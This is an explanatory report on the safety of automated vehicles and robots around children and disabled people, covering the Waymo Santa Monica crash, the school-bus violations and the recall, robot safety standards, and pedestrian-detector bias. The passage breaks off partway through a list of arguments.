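NHTSA has not announced a conclusion to its investigation. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters story from November 9, 2026, mentions the investigation but reports no outcome. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

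### Would an attentive driver have hit her harder?

Waymo argues that the crash shows the benefit of its software. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That would have been much worse for her, because a car going 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one going 6 mph.

Waymo calls its model driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict." *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which covers situations in which a driver has to respond to someone else's surprising behavior. Its reaction time comes from data on human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. The faster a surprising event unfolds, the sooner the model reacts. Waymo makes the model stricter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists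 by shortening its reaction time.

Once the model driver reacts, Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever works best. So far the comparison is demanding, because a real driver has to choose without knowing how each option would turn out. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human performs at this level, because everybody looks away from the road at times.

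If the Waymo car and the model both brake at 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), which is hard braking on a dry road, the model takes about 1.3 meters to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. The Waymo car takes about 3.6 meters to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, so it must have started braking about 2.3 meters earlier, or three-tenths of a second at 17 mph. Waymo's claim requires little more than that head start, which is entirely believable for a computer.

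Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to the comparison's starting point. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that the right standard is a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks. NIEON covers what happens once the child appears, not whether the car should already have been more cautious. Koopman considers a child stepping out from among stopped cars at drop-off time an ordinary event that a driver should expect.

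Waymo's phrase "this same situation" presumably means that its model driver was also going 17 mph. If so, the model cannot test Koopman's objection, because it starts from the speed that Koopman criticizes.

In Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) distinguish between staying out of a conflict and responding well once in one. They tested only the second, in simulations of 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10. On staying out of conflicts, Waymo (2022) reported that in an earlier study its software had prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent maneuver, for example by slowing down early. That finding supports Koopman's view of what matters and shows that Waymo's cars can drive this way, but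 not that one did so on 24th Street.

A newer Waymo model could address the objection more directly. The "reference driver," developed with the Delft University of Technology, can also simulate how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids a conflict (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's announcement does not include a result for the Santa Monica crash. The research paper, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), comes with code that outside researchers can use. To simulate this crash properly, they would also need the car's recording of the street, including what its sensors could detect in the seconds before the girl appeared.

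### What speed would have been slow enough?

A driver can stop in time only if the distance needed to stop is no longer than the distance to the point where a hidden person might step out. Call that distance *d*, the reaction time *t* and the braking rate *a*. A car going at speed *v* travels *vt* before the brakes take hold and another *v*²/2*a* while braking. At the highest safe speed, the two add up to *d*:

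*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = *d*

Multiplying by 2*a* gives the quadratic equation *v*² + 2*atv* − 2*ad* = 0, and its positive solution is

*v* = √((*at*)² + 2*ad*) − *at*

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within 5 meters from a speed of up to about 5.6 meters per second, or 12.5 mph (*at* is 3.5 and 2*ad* is 70, so *v* = √82.25 − 3.5). These inputs are illustrative and do not come from the crash record. From 17 mph, the same car would need 7.9 meters to stop, including 3.8 meters before it began to slow.

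The safe speed depends heavily on how far ahead the person appears, as well as on the driver's reactions and the road surface:

| Distance at which the person appears | 0.5 s reaction, dry road (7 m/s²) | 1 s reaction, dry road (7 m/s²) | 0.5 s reaction, slippery road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 8.6 mph | 5.7 mph | 7.4 mph |
| 5 m | 12.5 mph | 8.7 mph | 10.4 mph |
| 8 m | 17.1 mph | 12.7 mph | 14.0 mph |
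| 10 m | 19.8 mph | 15.1 mph | 16.0 mph |
| 15 m | 25.5 mph | 20.3 mph | 20.4 mph |

In the 5-meter example, a driver who started at 17 mph would still be going about 14 mph when they reached the child, which happens to match Waymo's figure for an attentive human. A driver with the same reactions who started at 12 mph would not touch her. Both sides could therefore be right, since the Waymo car may have done better than an attentive human going 17 mph but worse than one going 12 mph.

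The Waymo car itself would not have needed to go that slowly. At a constant braking rate, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every meter. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph to about 6 mph, and 17² − 6² is 253, which is the square of 15.9, so it could have stopped completely from nearly 16 mph over the same braking distance. This holds for any constant braking rate, and a lower speed would also have shortened the distance the car covered before braking. If the girl had appeared at the same distance ahead, driving a little more than 1 mph slower would have been enough.

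The NTSB places the impact in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph school zone. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, an account of a visit to the site, says that the car was speeding, but it assumes that the lower limit applied. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* suggests that the car was probably over the limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the location of the impact doesn't prove it. If the car began to react 5 meters before the impact, it had about 7 meters after leaving the 15-mph zone to speed up from 15 to 17 mph. The car had just turned the corner, and gentle acceleration would have been enough.

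If the car obeyed both limits, it sped up because the legal limit had changed, even though the danger remained because the line of stopped vehicles continued past the sign. A rule that let the car speed up only after it had passed the line would have been more cautious than the law. Driving at 12.5 mph instead of 17 mph would have added about five seconds per 100 meters.

The formula cannot make a street completely safe, because someone has to choose *d*. A child can step out 2 meters in front of a car, and no practical speed allows for that beside every parked vehicle in a city at all hours. But a car can detect that it is beside a school and a line of stopped vehicles at drop-off time without recognizing any particular person as a child. It can also leave more room beside stopped vehicles, so that anyone who steps out is visible for longer before reaching its path.

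It is unclear how fast careful people drive past that school at 8:30 a.m. College Towns reports stop signs about 50 yards apart and says cars should creep through at drop-off, but its account is based on a Saturday visit, when there was no school traffic. Measuring human drivers' speeds on a few school mornings would show whether 17 mph was typical there. It would not settle whether a typical speed is good enough for a car that Waymo can reprogram.

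### Passing stopped school buses

In dozens of reported cases, Waymo cars failed to stop or stay stopped for school buses, as Texas law requires drivers to do. A stopped school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm because children may be crossing. That is a very clear warning, whereas the car on 24th Street had little warning of the particular child.

NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Reports from Austin, Texas, soon followed. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter from the Austin school district's senior counsel about a car that passed a bus "while the student was still in the road." On November 24, NHTSA's Tanya Topka wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents the district had documented. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), she asked whether the company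 would stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

By then, Waymo had installed a fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed in December, the company updated all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. It knew of 12 citations, all from before the update was complete, and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 cars but did not change how they drove, because Waymo had already updated them.

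The violations continued. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin district had confirmed 24 in total by January 20, 2026, including one from the previous week. Education Week (2026) gives 23 for Austin and nine for Atlanta. Reuters still reported 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta in November 2026. The 19 matches the count in Topka's email from a year before, so it probably leaves out all violations after the fix.

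NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12. A school bus was loading students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car approaching from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past with the stop arms still extended.

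The software could have rejected this answer, but it accepted it and the car left a safe position. Better recognition of buses would help, since the car would then need the assistant's help less often. Waymo could also treat the two possible answers differently. When the assistant says that the signals are off, the car could stay put until the bus moves or a second person confirms the answer. The car may drive into a child if that answer is wrong, whereas a mistaken report that the signals are on only makes it wait for a minute or so.

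Human drivers did no better at that stop, where they drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. According to Koopman, Waymo has said it is confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman thinks Waymo's cars may be about ten times worse, but does not show a calculation. Settling the question would require knowing how often each kind of driver meets a bus with its signals on and how often each passes one. The school districts' cameras record violations, but only Waymo knows how many buses its cars have stopped for.

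Being no worse than the average driver is a low standard for Waymo, because a fault in its software affects thousands of cars. Each car will repeat the same mistake in similar conditions until the company fixes it, whereas one person running a stop arm does not cause other drivers to do the same.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of the fix, covering 2,895 cars. These make up nearly three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Neither side disputes that some cars passed buses after the update, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations NHTSA identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total remains confidential and notes that opening a review is not a finding that the fix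 failed. NHTSA could still press for another recall.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. If so, that is progress, because the period includes several months of school. But a citation requires a camera on the bus and someone to act on the footage, so violations in a district without stop-arm cameras could go uncited. The figure would be more informative if Waymo also reported how many active school buses its cars met and whether it restricted where or when they drove.

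### Blind pedestrians, wheelchair users and guide dogs

The clearest case of an automated vehicle injuring a disabled pedestrian happened in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics. On August 26, 2021, a Toyota e-Palette, a small self-driving shuttle with operators on board, hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired Japanese judo athlete, at a crosswalk. He was bruised and had to withdraw from his event.

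Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, said that the bus had stopped at a junction and that an operator was using manual controls to start it again. It was moving at 1 or 2 km/h. Toyota later said that the bus detected Kitazono and braked automatically, and that the operator also braked, but that the bus touched him before it stopped. The operators told police that they had seen someone but expected the person to notice the bus and stop.

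The sensors worked and the bus was barely moving. The mistake was assuming that the pedestrian would adapt, which a blind pedestrian had no good way to do. A person made this mistake, but software can make it too if it learns from ordinary encounters, in which most pedestrians look up and wait. Toyota suspended the shuttles and brought them back a few days later with louder warning sounds and more staff. More staff at the crossings would help a blind athlete, but a louder warning still leaves him to work out where the bus is and get out of its way.

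A bus that moves off only when the crosswalk is empty avoids the problem, whoever is crossing. White cane laws, which govern how drivers treat blind pedestrians, take a somewhat similar approach.

None of the federal investigations into Waymo described above centers on a wheelchair user or a guide dog, and the closest is one of the school-bus cases. On January 14, 2026, two days after the remote assistant's mistake, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB. Some children on these routes may need longer to board or cross, so a driver who loses patience and pulls away early endangers them more.

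The lack of other cases is only weak evidence that driverless cars treat disabled pedestrians well, because federal crash reports cover only incidents that involve a crash. A robotaxi that stops across a curb ramp to let a passenger out can keep a wheelchair user in the street, as the delivery robot in Pittsburgh did, without touching anyone, and the trip will still look successful in the company's records.

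Guide dog users can have trouble telling whether an electric car has stopped for them, because many blind pedestrians listen for an engine and an electric car makes almost no sound when standing still. If the car waits for the pedestrian to cross while the pedestrian waits for a sign of the car, neither will move. A human driver can lower the window and speak, but a driverless car needs another way to signal that it has stopped. It must then stay stopped long enough for the person to cross.

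### Crosswalks and injury rates

There is little public evidence on how often driverless cars yield at crosswalks. In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, described how Waymo cars repeatedly drove past him as he tried to cross at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. His account shows a real problem at that crosswalk at that time, but not how often the whole fleet fails to yield, and Waymo has replaced its software many times since.

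Hesitant pedestrians may fare worse than Fowler did. A car's software has to predict whether a person standing at the curb is about to cross. Someone who steps out confidently is easy to predict. An older person with a walker may wait until the car is clearly stopping, and the software could wrongly predict that the person won't cross. Cars would then be less reliable at yielding to the people who most need them to. To check whether this happens, observers would have to record crossings by people with different speeds and habits.

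Waymo says that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figure as a 92% reduction, which is the same claim, since one-twelfth is about 8%.

A difference this large would be hard to explain by data errors alone. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so it cannot improve the figure by blaming the pedestrian, and the Santa Monica crash would be included. Crash databases also miss some collisions between human drivers and pedestrians, which makes human drivers look safer than they are unless analysts correct for it.

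The choice of human drivers for the comparison matters more. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that an average includes the worst drivers. Drunk, distracted and speeding drivers cause a large share of serious crashes, so a car can beat the average by a wide margin and still be less careful than a sober parent driving past a school. The human drivers must also be on similar streets. When Waymo prepared to expand from suburban Chandler to San Francisco and central Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues found eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Waymo's cars would look too dangerous if compared with people driving on quieter streets, and too safe if compared with people on busier ones.

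As with blocked sidewalks, an overall figure can obscure what happens to a small group, such as children or disabled people. Pedestrian injuries could fall by 92% with no fall in injuries to children, if few of the injured were children to begin with. There is no evidence that this has happened, and driverless cars probably protect children too, because they have no human driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo could check by publishing pedestrian injuries by age group, but injuries to children are rare, so the numbers may be too small for a firm answer.

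Waymo's test program scores simulated collisions with children more strictly than those with adults. A collision with an adult pedestrian counts as a serious injury event if the estimated risk of serious injury is at least 10%. For a child, Kusano and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5%, because the lower part of a car is more likely to hit a child's body. NHTSA has asked whether Waymo's cars also slow down more where children are likely to be.

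## What changes in warehouses, shops and hospitals?

A warehouse robot has an easier job than a robotaxi outside a school, because the company running the warehouse decides who comes in. The company can train those people, paint lanes on the floor and fence off the most dangerous spots. A shop or hospital can do some of this for its staff but very little for its visitors.

### How a warehouse robot avoids hitting people

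A driverless truck typically carries laser scanners, a form of lidar, that sweep a flat plane a little above the floor. Engineers define two zones around the truck in software. The truck slows when something enters the outer zone and stops when something enters the inner one. If the scanners miss a person, a pressure-sensitive bumper should stop the truck on contact.

The main international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks is ISO 3691-4 (*Industrial trucks*, 2023). It requires brakes that come on automatically if the truck loses control of its speed or steering, according to the American National Standards Institute. The brakes must also be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people.

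The stop zone therefore has to grow with speed. Suppose a truck reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at a gentle 1 m/s² to keep its load in place. The formula used for the Santa Monica crash gives a stopping distance of 2.6 meters from 2 m/s and 0.8 meters from 1 m/s. If the truck slows down, it can safely use a smaller zone and pass someone it would otherwise have to stop for.

Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from a maker of safety equipment, describes how an automated truck should respond when a person steps into an aisle. If the person stands in the middle and the truck cannot pass with 500 mm (about 20 inches) of clearance, it stops. If the person stands at one edge, the truck may be able to slow down, shrink its zones and steer around them. If this would bring it within 500 mm of the wall, the company must designate that strip an "operating hazard zone,"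 add warnings and limit the truck to 1.2 m/s (2.7 mph). Pilz says workers need instruction about the trucks in all these cases.

Certification is good evidence that a driverless truck will stop for people, but not that it will move out of their way, because only the stopping function is safety-rated. Pilz lists the required reliability for detecting people as performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

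The clearance rule also doesn't guarantee room to pass. A wheelchair user needs at least 32 inches, so a truck that stops in the middle of an aisle with 20 inches free on each side blocks their way.

### Would it detect a child, a cane or a footrest?

To check that a truck detects people, testers put two cylinders in its path. The ISO 3691-4 cylinders represent a person lying down and a person standing, and they reflect only 2% to 6% of the light that hits them, like dark clothing (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*).

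*Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development* (Norcross, Bostelman and Falco, 2015) gives the dimensions from EN 1525, an older European standard. The US standard used the same dimensions.

| Test object | Size | Likely body part | Maximum force to trigger the bumper (EN 1525) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying cylinder | 200 mm across, 600 mm long | Torso or upper leg | 750 newtons |
| Upright cylinder | 70 mm across, 400 mm tall | Lower leg | 250 newtons |

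Neither standard stated which body parts the cylinders represent, so Norcross and colleagues inferred them. ISO 3691-4 replaced EN 1525, according to BSI's *Industrial trucks* (2020). It probably kept the same cylinder sizes, since it still uses one lying and one standing cylinder.

A truck that passes this test would probably detect a standing child, but with less margin. Memmesheimer and colleagues built a test object representing a five-year-old for a litter-collecting robot in a public park. It is a meter tall and tapers from 12 cm across to 4.5 cm at the ground. Below a height of about 16 cm, it is thinner than the 70 mm standing cylinder. A scanner has to sweep lower than 20 cm to hit the lying cylinder, so only a beam between about 16 and 20 cm high would pass the lying test and also meet the child-sized object where it is at least as wide as the standing cylinder. A lower beam may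 still detect a child, but the test does not show that it will. A small hand or foot on the floor could be entirely below the beam.

A white cane is harder to detect. The park test included a hiking pole 2 cm thick, because a robot that ignores one can make a person fall, and a white cane is even thinner. The truck would most likely detect the blind person's legs, but the tip of the cane is well ahead of them, so the truck could knock the cane away or roll over it before stopping.

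With a wheelchair user, the truck's likely error is to overestimate the distance. Footrests often clear the floor by only a few inches, so a beam 16 cm up may pass over the footrest and the user's toes and hit the shins. The truck would detect the person but overestimate the gap by most of the length of the person's foot. A slightly larger stop zone would fix this, but the truck would stop more often.

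The park robot's depth camera detected most of the test objects but missed a chrome pipe 1.1 cm thick, representing the leg of a charcoal grill. A similar camera might miss a hospital drip stand, which is also a thin, shiny pole and may be connected to a patient. The camera was not safety-rated, so the robot's bumper was the only certified protection against hitting someone.

Robots can sense objects close to the floor better without expensive equipment. Shih, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments*, report that robots' usual sensors often miss small objects near the base. They projected a laser stripe onto the floor and used a camera and small computer to look for gaps in it, typically of 5 mm or more. In the laboratory, the system detected every medium and large object they tried, including a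 shoe, but occasionally missed rubber bands and narrow zip ties.

The robot also has to respond correctly to what it detects. In Shih and colleagues' table of responses, it stops for a hand, a foot, a fallen worker or a chair leg, but drives over a washer or a marker pen. The table does not mention canes or footrests. Running over an unidentified thin object in a factory may only break a pen, but a hospital robot should stop for one because it could be a cane or a footrest.

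The bumper is a weak last resort for these people. Norcross and colleagues found that one plastic bumper worked well in head-on collisions, but its switch did not respond at angles of more than about 30 degrees. When they pressed on its side near the vehicle, the bumper moved almost 250 mm without triggering. A child who runs into the side of a turning robot could be hit this way. The permitted forces are also hard to justify for a child, because neither standard gave a biomechanical basis for them. The 250 newtons allowed on the upright cylinder is well above the 140 newtons allowed for clamping a lower leg in an early draft for industrial robot arms, though many experts considered that draft too cautious.

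### Where the warehouse assumptions fail

According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, industrial tests assume healthy working adults who know the risks, and consider harm to one person at a time. In a shop, the nearest person may be a toddler behind a display. In an airport, a robot that stops for one traveler may force the people behind it to stop too, including some who are carrying luggage and looking at a departure board. MassRobotics, which hosted a workshop on public-facing robots in September 2025, concludes that robots, not people, must adapt in such places.

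ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, does not cover the additional hazards of trucks intended for public zones, which it defines as spaces open to people without specific training, instruction or awareness. A shop therefore can't rely on a robot's warehouse certificate to show that it is safe around customers.

A robot that stops for people can still endanger those who haven't been trained to work around it. Warehouse workers can learn that a stopped driverless truck may start again by itself once its path is clear. A blind visitor who finds the same truck with a cane might mistake it for furniture and lean on it. If the visitor's legs are outside the stop zone, the truck may drive off while the visitor is still leaning on it.

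Memmesheimer and colleagues observed other problems when they evaluated robots for public places in Germany. A robot sweeping a pedestrian underpass turned around at the end of each lane and left only about 60 cm (less than 24 inches) between itself and the wall, which is too narrow for a wheelchair user. The park robot sometimes turned so sharply that people had to get out of its way quickly. It was designed to drive itself at 0.3 m/s, but it went faster under remote control and then exceeded the acceptable impact force. If a hospital lets staff steer a robot remotely, the speed limit should apply in that mode too.

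These were one-day evaluations with a few trials, mostly by experts who knew what the robot was. They show that the problems occur, but not how often. The sweeping robot did pass its own tests, stopping for a black cylinder and at the edge of a staircase.

### Standards for shops and hospitals

Two standards, ISO 13482 and UL 3300, address robots that work among the public. Floor-cleaning robots, common in supermarkets and airports, have a separate standard.

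| Standard | Machines covered | People nearby | Provision for children and disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 (2023) | Driverless industrial trucks | Mainly trained workers | Test cylinders modeled on adults |
| ISO 13482 (2024 draft) | Service robots up to 20 km/h | Users and the public | Manufacturers must consider whether some safety data suit older people and children |
| UL 3300 | Robots that serve, inform, teach or entertain | General public | Safeguards for different classes of user |
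| IEC 63327 | Commercial floor-cleaning robots | Crowds | Person detection tested with a black cylinder |

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covered personal care robots. BSI's *Robots at your service*, a guide to that edition, warns that these robots could seriously injure people who may be vulnerable because of age, illness or disability. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the next edition, extends the standard to service robots generally. Its catalog entry lists a final draft in the approval phase.

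The 2024 draft mentions children and older people in a footnote about two standards it relies on, one on how fast parts of the body approach a machine and the other on designing machinery to fit the body. Manufacturers who use figures from these standards must consider whether the figures suit the robot's "intended users," especially older people and children. But a child in a hospital corridor is not an intended user of a robot that carries linen, so a manufacturer could follow the footnote without considering that child.

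Under a more promising provision of the draft, how reliable a safety function must be depends partly on whether a person could avoid the harm. A manufacturer who assumes that patients cannot jump aside should therefore need a more reliable stopping function. The draft also has a clause on making people aware of robots.

UL 3300 covers robots that run without instructed or skilled staff in places such as restaurants, grocery stores and banks, according to its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement. The robots must pose no danger in normal use or foreseeable misuse, which surely includes a child climbing on one. The publisher's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* lists safeguards for mobility and for different classes of user. Its *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) promotes the standard as protecting disabled people. Before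 buying a robot, a hospital or shop could test that claim by asking the manufacturer for results showing how well it detects a white cane, a wheelchair footrest and a drip stand.

A buyer may be unsure which of these standards applies, because ISO 3691-4 refers readers to ISO 13482 for trucks in public zones, while the ISO 13482 draft excludes trucks that ISO 3691-4 covers. The draft does apply to a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope, so it probably covers a truck sold for both warehouses and shops. ISO 13482 does not cover floor cleaners, and ANSI lists them among UL 3300's exclusions. A supermarket's delivery robot and floor scrubber may therefore meet different requirements, although the same customers have to get past both.

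### Deaf workers and audible alarms

*From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) lists audible alarms, reversing alarms and high-visibility clothing among the measures that protect workers from mobile robots. The alarms don't help deaf workers, and they may do little for hearing workers who wear ear protection.

An alarm matters little where the scanners are fully active, because the truck should stop whether or not anyone hears it. The danger is greater where a truck picks up or sets down a load. Pilz notes that detection may have to be reduced there, since the load itself would otherwise trigger a stop. Workers then rely more on warnings, and a deaf worker with their back to the truck will miss both a beep and a flashing light. A vibrating pager could help, but a barrier that keeps everyone out during the transfer would be more reliable.

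Combining several kinds of signal can help reach people with different disabilities, but Memmesheimer and colleagues' panel worried that colors, blinking lights, projected symbols and speech together would overwhelm people in the confined space of the underpass.

### What injury records can show

Workplace injury records are a poor guide to how robots treat bystanders. US employers must log certain injuries to their employees, but not to customers, patients or visitors. The toddler who was scraped and bruised in a collision with a Knightscope robot at a shopping center would not appear in such a log. An employee with the same injuries might not either, because the rules leave out injuries that need only first aid.

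The standard federal incident form has a field for a worker's date of birth but none for disability. Researchers with access to the forms could therefore check whether robots injure older workers more often, but they couldn't do the same for deaf workers. Injury records also don't cover cases where a robot blocks someone's way without hurting them.

A low count of injured children or disabled visitors in warehouses would be weak evidence that robots there are safe for them, because few such visitors go in. Injury counts in hospitals also need to be compared with the number of encounters. If a robot passed 1,000 wheelchair users without injuring any, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

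The MassRobotics workshop called for standardized incident reports modeled on aviation safety and backed by limited "black box" data from the robot. To cover obstruction as well as injury, the reports would need to include cases without contact and record how long the person had to wait. They should also record whether the person was using a cane, wheelchair or other aid, which staff can often note without asking about a diagnosis.

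## Must a robot recognise age or disability to yield well?

A robot has to detect a person before it can yield, but often it needs only their position, their speed and how much room they take up, not whether they are seven years old, blind or recovering from surgery. Whether the software should also try to identify who is vulnerable depends partly on how well it can do so.

### Where detection and prediction fail

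Sensors produce raw data, such as camera pixels and lidar points. Detection software picks out people and objects, usually by drawing a box around each one, and gives each box a label such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist." Prediction software then estimates where everyone will be over the next few seconds, often using the label as well as recent movement. The robot plans its path around those predictions, so an early mistake can affect every later step.

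Children are hardest to detect at a distance. A person's height in a camera image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance, so a 1.1-meter child 20 meters away looks as tall as a 1.76-meter adult 32 meters away. If the software can only detect people who are at least a certain number of pixels tall, a car approaching at 25 mph will detect the adult about a second earlier than the child. Detection distance matters less for a sidewalk robot, which is slow enough to react to someone a few meters away. Its main difficulty is predicting what a child will do next.

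A driving model can mislabel a wheelchair user who moves in an unusual way. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, describes a researcher who tested a model on images of a friend who pushes herself backward in her wheelchair with her feet. The model did not recognize the friend as a person and indicated that the vehicle should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her. Moura presents this as anecdotal evidence, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

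Recognizing the wheelchair might not have saved her, because software that has learned from people rolling forward may predict that she will go the way her chair faces. 1Cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier* claims that later models, trained to recognize wheelchair users, ran into the same friend with "greater confidence" for this reason. The page is a set of study notes, so it is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. The software should give more weight to measured movement than to the label, since half a second of lidar readings would show which way she was going.

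The software will usually detect a blind pedestrian's body even if it misses her white cane. But it may then wrongly predict that she will step aside, as the Toyota shuttle's operators did at the Tokyo Paralympics.

A slow walker is easy to detect and label as a pedestrian. But if the software assumes a typical pace of 1.2 meters per second, it will predict that the person will cross a three-meter path in 2.5 seconds. Someone walking at half that speed needs five seconds, so they will still be in the way of a robot that arrives after three. Measuring the person's speed fixes this without estimating their age, but it does not show whether someone who has stopped to rest is about to set off again.

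### How often detectors miss children

The figures comparing children with adults come from research software that is now several years old. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images from four datasets, in which the researchers had labeled 19,524 adults and 591 children by hand. They counted a person as missed if the detector drew no box that overlapped the correct one by more than half.

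| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Average of all eight, at night | 37.7% | 63.2% |

The two most accurate detectors missed children about five times as often as adults, while PRNet, the least accurate, missed children only 1.4 times as often. A company could therefore switch to a much better detector that still misses children far more often than adults. An overall score would barely show this gap, because the images contained 33 adults for every child.

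These results support the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's warning about biased detectors most strongly for children. The average gap was 0.4 percentage points between pedestrians with lighter and darker skin and 1.2 points between men and women, and neither gap was statistically significant. At night, however, the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

Li and colleagues suspect that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. Moura argues that recognition failures come from developers' decisions, not from some people being harder to recognize. Both explanations are probably partly right for children. A smaller body does cover fewer pixels, but a company can choose a sharper camera, more training images of children or a lower speed.

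These miss rates are for single images, not the chance that a car fails to detect a child at all. A car takes many images per second and usually has lidar or radar as well. If misses were independent from one image to the next, a detector that missed 26% of children would miss the same child three times in a row less than 2% of the time. But a child standing in shadow is still in shadow a tenth of a second later, so the true figure lies somewhere between 2% and 26%. The test also left out people who were less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, who are the hardest to detect.

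Newer software may do better, but *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) does not show whether the gap between children and adults has closed. The study included three versions of a more recent detector, YOLOv12, but compared body positions and hidden body parts, not ages. Hiding a person's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. A parked car can therefore make anyone behind it harder to detect, especially a child. A hood one meter high hides an adult's legs but leaves only the top of a small child's head visible.

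### How well detectors recognize mobility aids

Mobility aids rarely appear in the large public datasets that developers use to train driving software, and when they do, the people using them are usually labeled only as "pedestrian." For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal parking lot and labeled about 28,000 images. They trained seven detectors on part of the footage and tested them on the rest. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and fall when a detector misses someone, gives the wrong label or misplaces the box marking a person's position.

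| Person | Best score by any of the seven detectors |
|---|---|
| Wheelchair user moving independently | 72.2 |
| Wheelchair user with someone pushing | 70.8 |
| Person resting with a walker | 53.9 |
| Person walking with a walker | 52.2 |
| Pedestrian without an aid | 44.1 |
| Cane user | 14.0 |

Liu and colleagues report that the software often confused cane users with pedestrians who had no aid, so the poor score for cane users does not mean that the detectors failed to find them. This mistake is harmless if a robot gives every pedestrian plenty of room, but dangerous if it gives extra room only to people it has labeled as cane users.

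The wheelchair scores may overstate real-world performance. The people in the footage were graduate students who did not use mobility aids in daily life, and they shared three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. A student pretending to need a walker probably moves more steadily than someone who does need one. The camera also stood on a four-meter pole, much higher than a camera on a car or delivery robot would be.

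Software can sometimes recognize the type of wheelchair too. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested four models on photographs from outside their training data. The intended use was a driverless car that would prepare its ramp and fastenings for an approaching passenger. The best model correctly classified chairs as manual or powered 92% of the time, whereas always answering "manual" would have been right 76% of the time. It identified 95% of the manual chairs but only 84% of the powered ones, which tend to be larger and heavier. Strong blur made all the models much less accurate.

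When the best model could skip the 30% of photographs on which its confidence was lowest, its accuracy on the rest rose to 98%. A parked car can similarly delay a decision by asking the passenger or waiting for a better view. A sidewalk robot two meters from a stranger must act even when its estimate is uncertain, so it needs a default behavior that is safe for anyone.

### Should robots look for vulnerable people?

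One position is that robots should identify vulnerable people and give them more room and time. It rests on four premises:

1. Some people need more room or time than others.
2. A robot that gave everyone as much as anyone might need would be too slow to be useful, or would get in the way itself.
3. Sensors can pick out many of the people who need more.
4. Giving these people more costs everyone else little.

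The opposing position is that robots should treat everyone as possibly vulnerable:

1. Many people who need more room or time look like everyone else, and software mislabels some of the others.
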